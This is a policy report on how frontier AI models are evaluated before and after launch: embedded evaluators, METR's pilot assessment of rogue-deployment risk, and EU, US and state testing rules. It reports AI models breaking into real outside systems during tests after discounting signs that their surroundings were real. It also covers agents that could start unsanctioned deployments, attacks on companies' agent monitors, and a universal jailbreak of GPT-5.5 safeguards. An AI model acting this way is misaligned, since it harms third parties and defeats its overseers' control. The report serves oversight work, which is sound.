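The developer holds the records of how people use its hosted model, and privacy is a good reason not to share them. Outsiders can instead use public collections such as WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

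Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. For kinds of misbehavior that graders detect partly from that reasoning, hiding the reasoning raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat contains only chats, so it can't be used to predict how agents behave when they use tools. It may also predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models.

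To protect privacy, a developer could also give evaluators a summary containing totals instead of conversations. It might list the share of conversations about each subject and the number that graders flagged, leaving out groups small enough to identify someone. Evaluators could then weight their own results by these shares. Suppose they find bad advice in 0.1% of programming requests, 1% of health requests and 3% of requests for emotional support. If they test equal numbers of each, the average is 1.4%. If the real shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, the rate in use is about 0.4%. If emotional support later grows to 20% of use at the expense of programming, the rate doubles to about 0.8% although the model hasn't changed. Use of ChatGPT had shifted in this way by the time of the GPT-4o update. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had started asking for deeply personal advice, which it had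 seen less of a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

Totals are less useful for finding new problems, since they count only what the developer has chosen to look for. They also depend on the grader's accuracy. If the true misbehavior rate is 10 per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags another 50 per 100,000, the reported rate will be six times the true rate. Evaluators need the grader's error rates and a list of the data the developer left out. OpenAI's study excluded business accounts, customers who connect their own software to the model, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of data sharing.

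### Stating a prediction before launch

A developer can make its safety tests easier to judge by publishing a forecast of the model's misbehavior before launch and checking it against real use. The forecast should give an expected rate and range for each kind of misbehavior, the product and period it covers, and the exact grading method. Without these details, the developer could later choose a favorable period or a more lenient grader. The forecast should also state what the developer will do if the rate is higher than expected.

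Suppose a developer predicts 10 cases of a behavior per 100,000 conversations, with a range of 5 to 20. If it checks only 10,000 conversations, it should expect one case, so finding none or two would be little evidence for or against the forecast. In 200,000 conversations it should expect 20 cases, and at most about 40 if the range is right. Finding 70 would be strong evidence that the forecast was wrong. The developer should also check whether its forecast was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate, because the forecast adds little if it wasn't.

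OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study is the clearest published example. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and fixed their forecasts before they looked at the results from real use, so the study is a fair test of the method. However, the final forecasts included a change they made to their software after GPT-5.4's release, so those forecasts could not have informed the decision to launch the model. They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and their audit after release found none.

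An outside evaluator can make forecasts too, but needs the developer's help to check them. It could publish its predicted rates and grading instructions, then ask the developer to grade real conversations with those instructions and return only the totals.

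## Placing outside evaluators inside companies before and between launches

Developers use their newest models internally before selling them, and outsiders normally can't see how. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a period, with access similar to that of staff, and can study both the unreleased model and the company's conduct. In 2026 this practice grew from a three-week visit by one person to teams of six at Anthropic and OpenAI.

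### Dangers that arise before release

In January 2025 METR argued that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally. Crash-testing a car before it goes on sale makes sense because the car mainly endangers its buyers, but METR compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories have to secure long before anyone makes a product from them. Switching a model off ends misuse by customers or staff, but a thief can still take the weights for as long as the company stores them.

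The danger also depends on how a company uses its models. Suppose an AI agent tries something harmful once in 100,000 tasks. At a company that gives its agents 10,000 tasks a day and stops 90% of harmful attempts, one attempt will succeed about every 100 days. At a company that gives them a million tasks a day and stops half the attempts, five will succeed every day. A pre-release test of the model would give the same result for both companies.

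The UK's AISI has suggested testing a model whenever its risk is likely to have changed. AISI would test a model when it first beats earlier ones on general benchmarks, even if it is still in training. It would test again after release if the developer adds a tool such as web search, or if outside researchers find new ways for users to bring out the model's abilities.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

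In 2026 several companies found that their models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four such incidents, which the company disclosed between July 30 and September 9. Anthropic had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. Meta confirmed a similar incident to CNN, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

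Delaying a launch would not have prevented these incidents, because the harm came from the testing itself. The Anthropic incidents also required two failures, a reckless model and a badly isolated test, and testing the model alone can't show how well a company isolates its tests. They are weaker evidence that unreleased models are especially dangerous, since a public model in the same environment might have behaved the same way.

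In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and Anthropic's internal use. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the year's incidents.

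METR investigated a hacking incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident in September. METR also searched its own tests, because outside evaluators can make the same mistakes as developers. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

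### METR's pilot with four companies

METR (2025) announced a plan in November 2025 to regularly assess each AI company as a whole instead of testing one model at a time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first exercise, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

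The procedure, as set out in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also supplied private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its research was progressing.
2. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
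3. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against a company's attempts to find and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

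METR also stated that the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR itself judged what was important. It removed some details that supported key claims without mentioning each removal, because it did not think those details changed the assessment.

The pilot let any company leave without explanation until it approved the release of its private information. This was a weakness because such departures can make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose 20% of companies have a serious problem, and half of those leave when they learn of it. Only 11% of the remaining companies will have one. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined the pilot and then left.

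METR disclosed other compromises. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is evidence about the industry, but a customer or official can't use it to work out which of the four companies is most at risk.

A fixed assessment period can also miss models. Suppose each assessment lasts one month, a new one starts every six months, and companies use each model internally for two months before launch. If launch dates are unrelated to assessment dates, only about half of the models will be in internal use during an assessment. METR's second exercise ran from August to October 2026, so its assessments have been about six months apart.

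### From reading reports to working inside

METR's access to Anthropic grew over the preceding year. When it reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found the report's evidence generally clear (METR, 2026).

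METR's next review was more critical. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, broad questions and framing, and noted that it had found answers to such surveys unreliable in earlier research.

Two exercises went further than reviewing documents. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October, another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, did the same for three weeks at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses in the companies' defenses, which testing a model on its own would not have revealed.

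The terms of METR's reviews changed as well. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but this doesn't show that a veto is harmless, because the public would never see a vetoed review.

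### The arrangements made in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. He compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. On October 15 Anthropic, which had also signed a White House accord on outside evaluation, announced that it had begun giving METR this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the company's reasons. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

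| Arrangement | Outside staff | Period | What they can see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Six | Continuing, announced in October | Internal tools and systems, nearly as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Equivalent to about 2.5 full-time | August 12 to October 29 | Private risk report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
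| Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Six from Apollo | Four months for Apollo | Material within each evaluator's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The comparison with Anthropic's risk assessment team comes from *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic also gave METR's staff company hardware and a place to work, which may protect Anthropic's secrets better than sending documents elsewhere. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in March 2026 and probed METR's systems in May, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

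If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI. METR's research assessment took about 28 person-weeks, and its three-week exercise at Anthropic in March took three person-weeks. More time lets evaluators follow up on what they find, but only within the agreed scope. A team allowed to examine only OpenAI's training methods, for instance, could spend four months there without learning how well the company protects its model weights.

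SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, but with less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

Other companies have done less. Google and Meta joined METR's pilot, and METR says it has worked with Amazon on trial risk assessments. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk have publicly backed embedded evaluators, but as of early December, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have announced which evaluators they would admit.

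### What METR learned about research at Anthropic

On November 5, four days before Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2, METR published its assessment of whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI, a danger that grows inside a company whether or not the company releases anything. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

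Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on that index had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said this lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

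METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, about 0.7 of the increase would come from AI and about 0.2 from other causes. METR considered this estimate substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could not see most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to a notice at the top, Anthropic redacted the report to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing the methods could make the danger worse. METR was free to share its main conclusions and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

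The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but its results range from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the earlier pace, and they cannot check how METR used the hidden evidence to settle on about twice the earlier pace.

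METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

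This affected how METR judged Anthropic's compliance with its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Given the timing, METR's work may have influenced the announcement, though Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion without it.

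### Dependence and conflicts of interest

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has legal powers and doesn't need the bank's goodwill. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit.

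METR refuses fees from AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can argue that it doesn't need those fees and could hire more people. It still depends on the companies for access, and it has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with them influenced the design of its four-company pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions.

Personal conflicts can be harder to notice. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. AEF-1 includes a question about whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the research assessment, but METR could still correctly answer no. METR disclosed the job talks itself, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them, but the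 AEF-1 question did not reveal them. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Goodfire has a different kind of conflict because Anthropic invested in it in 2025 and it now assesses Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. If Anthropic still has a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the experts who write their medical guidelines. Someone with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluation team could similarly let a member with such ties collect data but not help decide the conclusions.

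METR says it softened some of its work to preserve relationships. But it also rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and publicly questioned whether the company had crossed its own threshold. The available evidence suggests that dependence on AI companies has affected what METR includes and how it words its findings more than it has affected its main conclusions.

### Access without a standard of evidence

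Even an evaluator with no conflicts and full access may not produce useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem in its title. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point about METR's new access, arguing that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

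Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims. Most of these claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants outside investigators to generate new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could form their own opinions and judge how well the investigators did their job.

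Outside evaluators can rarely publish everything. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR described its methods in an appendix but did not release its prompts or code. Apollo Research argues that outside reviewers can be useful even when they publish very little. A reviewer could examine sensitive records of how a company trained a model and report only the conclusion, which would make the company's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. Apollo also argues that outside specialists could develop expertise in detecting scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) by working with several developers. That would require such reviews to become normal practice instead of a favor from one cooperative company.

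A reviewer's conclusion is enough on its own when the question has an agreed test. If a company claims that it never trained a model on the hidden reasoning its monitors rely on, a reviewer with the training records could confirm or deny it. There was no agreed test for the pace of research at Anthropic. Two competent reviewers could have read the same ambiguous evidence differently, so readers needed to see the evidence or at least hear from a second reviewer who had seen it.

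### Minimum conditions for embedded evaluators

On September 18, 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed an open letter, published as the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions for credible work inside AI companies. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to some of them:

| Condition | What the signatories ask for | METR at Anthropic |
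|---|---|---|
| Independence | Full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts, no ownership by AI companies or other significant business with them, no payment that depends on the findings | METR takes no payment, but one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic |
| Several viewpoints | Multiple evaluation organizations, free to report disagreements | Anthropic uses other evaluators but gives them less access |
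| Openness | Published methods, findings and terms, direct contact with the board, and only limited, temporary redactions | METR disclosed the redactions, which covered most of its best evidence |
| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against lawsuits, and funding that continues after unwelcome findings | METR does not rely on Anthropic's money, but needs its permission to continue |
| Deep access | The same systems, data and offices as senior staff doing similar work, and private conversations with employees | METR has nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors |

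The signatories would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic could probably justify many of its November redactions on those grounds, so the requirement that redactions be temporary might make more difference. A research method that would help competitors in November 2026 may be common knowledge two years later, and publishing the evidence then would let readers check METR's judgement.

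A second evaluator would help sooner. If Anthropic showed the redacted evidence to another organization, that organization could say whether it agreed with METR's estimate without revealing any details. Its agreement would be most convincing if it had written down its own estimate before seeing METR's.

The conditions are voluntary, and Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1 also apply to parts of the letter. For example, the signatories rule out evaluators owned by AI companies but do not specify how long an evaluator must wait after leaving an AI company. They describe embedded evaluation as a supplement to wider public transparency and to access for independent researchers.

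### How much assurance an inspection can give

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe the strength of such inspections. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

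METR has not assigned a level to its work at Anthropic. Its research assessment went deeper than a short test of one model, because METR could question staff and compare private documents with public ones. But the assessment lasted only 11 weeks and relied heavily on data and answers from Anthropic, so it could not have ruled out a determined attempt to mislead METR.

Employee-like access can make it harder for a company to deceive evaluators if they can search its systems themselves. Suppose a company leaves 5% of its safety incidents out of the file it prepares for them. Evaluators who read only the file could not notice the omission. If they instead picked 60 incidents at random from the original records and looked for each one in the file, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

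## Laws and government agreements that set when testing happens

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom required companies to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. The EU requires developers to test their most powerful models, California requires them to publish a report by launch day, and most other arrangements are voluntary. Developers therefore decide for themselves whether a model's test results are good enough to release it.

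| Rule or agreement | Stage that triggers testing | Who tests | Can the result stop a release? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Before a high-risk-tier general model enters the EU market, then throughout its life | Developer; the EU's AI Office can also test | The developer decides at launch, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, plus set points during development | Developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Signatories promise not to release a model with unacceptable risks | Voluntary to sign |
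| US testing agreements | Before and after release | Federal government | No | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | Federal government | No | No |
| White House Accord | Training and deployment, with no set test date | Company staff and an outside auditor | No rule on release | No |
| California's SB 53 | Report due by launch; regular summaries on internal use | Developer, which must disclose any outside testing | No | Yes |
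| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Developer | No | From January 1, 2027 |
| UK testing | Usually shortly before release | UK AI Security Institute | No | No |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they have "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, attack it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks. The Act's preamble adds that testing should happen especially before the model first goes on the market, and that the testers can be internal or external, so the Act doesn't require an outside evaluator.

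The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets when testing happens for companies that sign it. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, and companies that refuse must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories promise a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market and lighter tests at set points during its development. Outside evaluators must take part unless, for the risk in question, the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed. A company can also go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

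The company makes both of these judgements itself. Comparing a new model with an older one makes sense when the new one is a small, cheap version of a model that outsiders have already tested. The comparison is harder to defend for a flagship model, since companies usually launch one because it can do more than the last. By launch, the company must give a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In some cases it can send an interim report and finish the full one up to 15 business days later. It does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve either report before launching.

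Signatories' duties continue after launch. They must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also normally update the report on their most capable models every six months. They promise selected outside evaluators free access to the released model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not sue these evaluators or close their accounts for good-faith work. This protection resembles the safe harbor Longpre and colleagues proposed, but covers only evaluators the company has accepted.

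The AI Office can test a model itself under Article 92 to check whether it complies when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. It may hire outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

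The developers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A model launched in autumn 2026 was therefore subject to both the duties and their enforcement, but the Commission's strongest power is still a remedy for problems found after launch.

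### Federal testing in the United States

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of the UK institute. It announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

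CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It describes the results as a basis for "voluntary product improvements" and does not mention any power to delay a launch.

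President Trump added a second voluntary process in June. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), lets developers give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Those partners may get the model well before the public does. If they get it two weeks before the public launch, the government could have it 44 days before that launch.

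The order calls for the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, to decide which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not qualify. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

In August the US government and leading AI companies agreed on the details of their testing arrangement but did not publish them. Drawing partly on anonymous sources, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies were told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and that their own staff would have limited access during the review. This could be the only American arrangement that restricts a company's internal use of a model while testers examine it. Testing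 a launch-ready model leaves little time to fix problems before release.

The framework appears not to cover models with downloadable weights, which nobody can recall after release. If so, the government reviews only hosted models, which a company can still withdraw.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review periods and list of trusted partners in this voluntary process could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". A company might submit its models for fear of losing government business or goodwill, even though no law required it to.

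### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls on a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
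2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers the whole period from training to public use, which is appropriate for dangers that arise before release. But it sets no date for the outside audit and doesn't require it to be finished before launch. A company could release a model in March, receive the auditor's report in June and still keep its promise.

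It also creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. A White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline doesn't set when the auditors must test a particular model.

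### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, and decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. By the day they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

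SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not prescribe any particular test. If a company promises in its framework to have an outside test done before every major launch, skipping one would break the law. A company that promises less is required to do less. The law therefore gives cautious companies a reason to keep their promises, but it also encourages less cautious companies to keep theirs vague.

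The law also covers models before release. Large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company could still use a model internally for two months and launch it before sending its quarterly summary. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out the law will also matter elsewhere.

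New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that ban when they amended the act to resemble California's, so New York will require disclosure, as well as incident reports within 72 hours, but won't require models to pass a test.

Both states define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, leaves out the single-incident condition, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the think tank FPF. If a model contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents, those deaths might count together under the federal draft but not under the state laws.

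### Who decided that GPT-5.5 was ready

The UK institute tests models by agreement and has no legal power to demand access to them. Its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 show that a government has little control even when a company cooperates.

The institute found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model it had tested on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release it with safeguards that blocked dangerous hacking requests from ordinary users. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards across many requests.

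OpenAI changed the safeguards and said other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. The institute could not properly test whether the final version worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an opinion piece in an AI policy newsletter, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

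This slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI also had results from outside testers, though the public got those results through OpenAI. The government's finding probably led to a safer product, and nobody has shown that the repaired safeguards failed. But it was OpenAI that decided the repair was good enough and that it didn't need to wait for the institute to check it.

### Bills before Congress

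Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published a draft on December 2, 2026, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to releases carried by Targeted News Service. The third is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which she has revised. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The table adds two proposals with different approaches to timing.

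| Proposal | When testing happens | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent verification organizations | Developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Before internal or public deployment | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Under an evaluation program run by a new regulator | Independent verification organizations | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
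| Anthropic's draft | Periodically | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Government can block only an imminent risk of specified kinds |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Before a model reaches the market | Department of Energy | Developer must take part in testing first |

Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which became public in October, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Hashim (2026),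 in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. An older and simpler bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require government testing for any developer above a set level of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

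The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is incomplete. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until someone approves it. If the government can only block models, a developer can launch unless officials act in time. In the GPT-5.5 case, an approval body could have waited until the institute had checked the repaired safeguards. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have needed evidence of an imminent catastrophe to block the launch, and an unchecked repair would probably not have been enough.

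A third option is a compulsory test with a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes this feature of a proposed federal framework called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the framework, CAISI would have to test each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. If the agency were understaffed, models would therefore launch untested, rather than being delayed as they would be under an approval rule.

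SAFE is the only one of the three bills in Congress that would test models before companies use them internally, so it could catch dangers that a test just before launch would miss. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill's emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost immediately, but most other rules would start after 18 months. If Anthropic kept releasing Mythos models 69 days apart, as it did with the last two, it would release about eight more before the main rules applied.

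### The dispute over approval before release

Supporters of mandatory rules base their case on irreversible harm, such as the misuse of published weights. Approval before release is the only rule that requires someone other than the developer to review the evidence while the model can still be changed, delayed or withheld.

They also argue that developers can't judge their own models impartially when a delay costs them money. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies can also withdraw from voluntary testing when it suits them, as Anthropic did when it refused to give Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute. Schiff made a similar argument for compulsory monitors inside companies, and *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls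 for a law that covers every company, including those that don't volunteer.

In September a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent evaluation. In the letter, published by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition called for testing models before both internal and public deployment. It didn't specifically ask for a license for each release, and a law could require testing without one.

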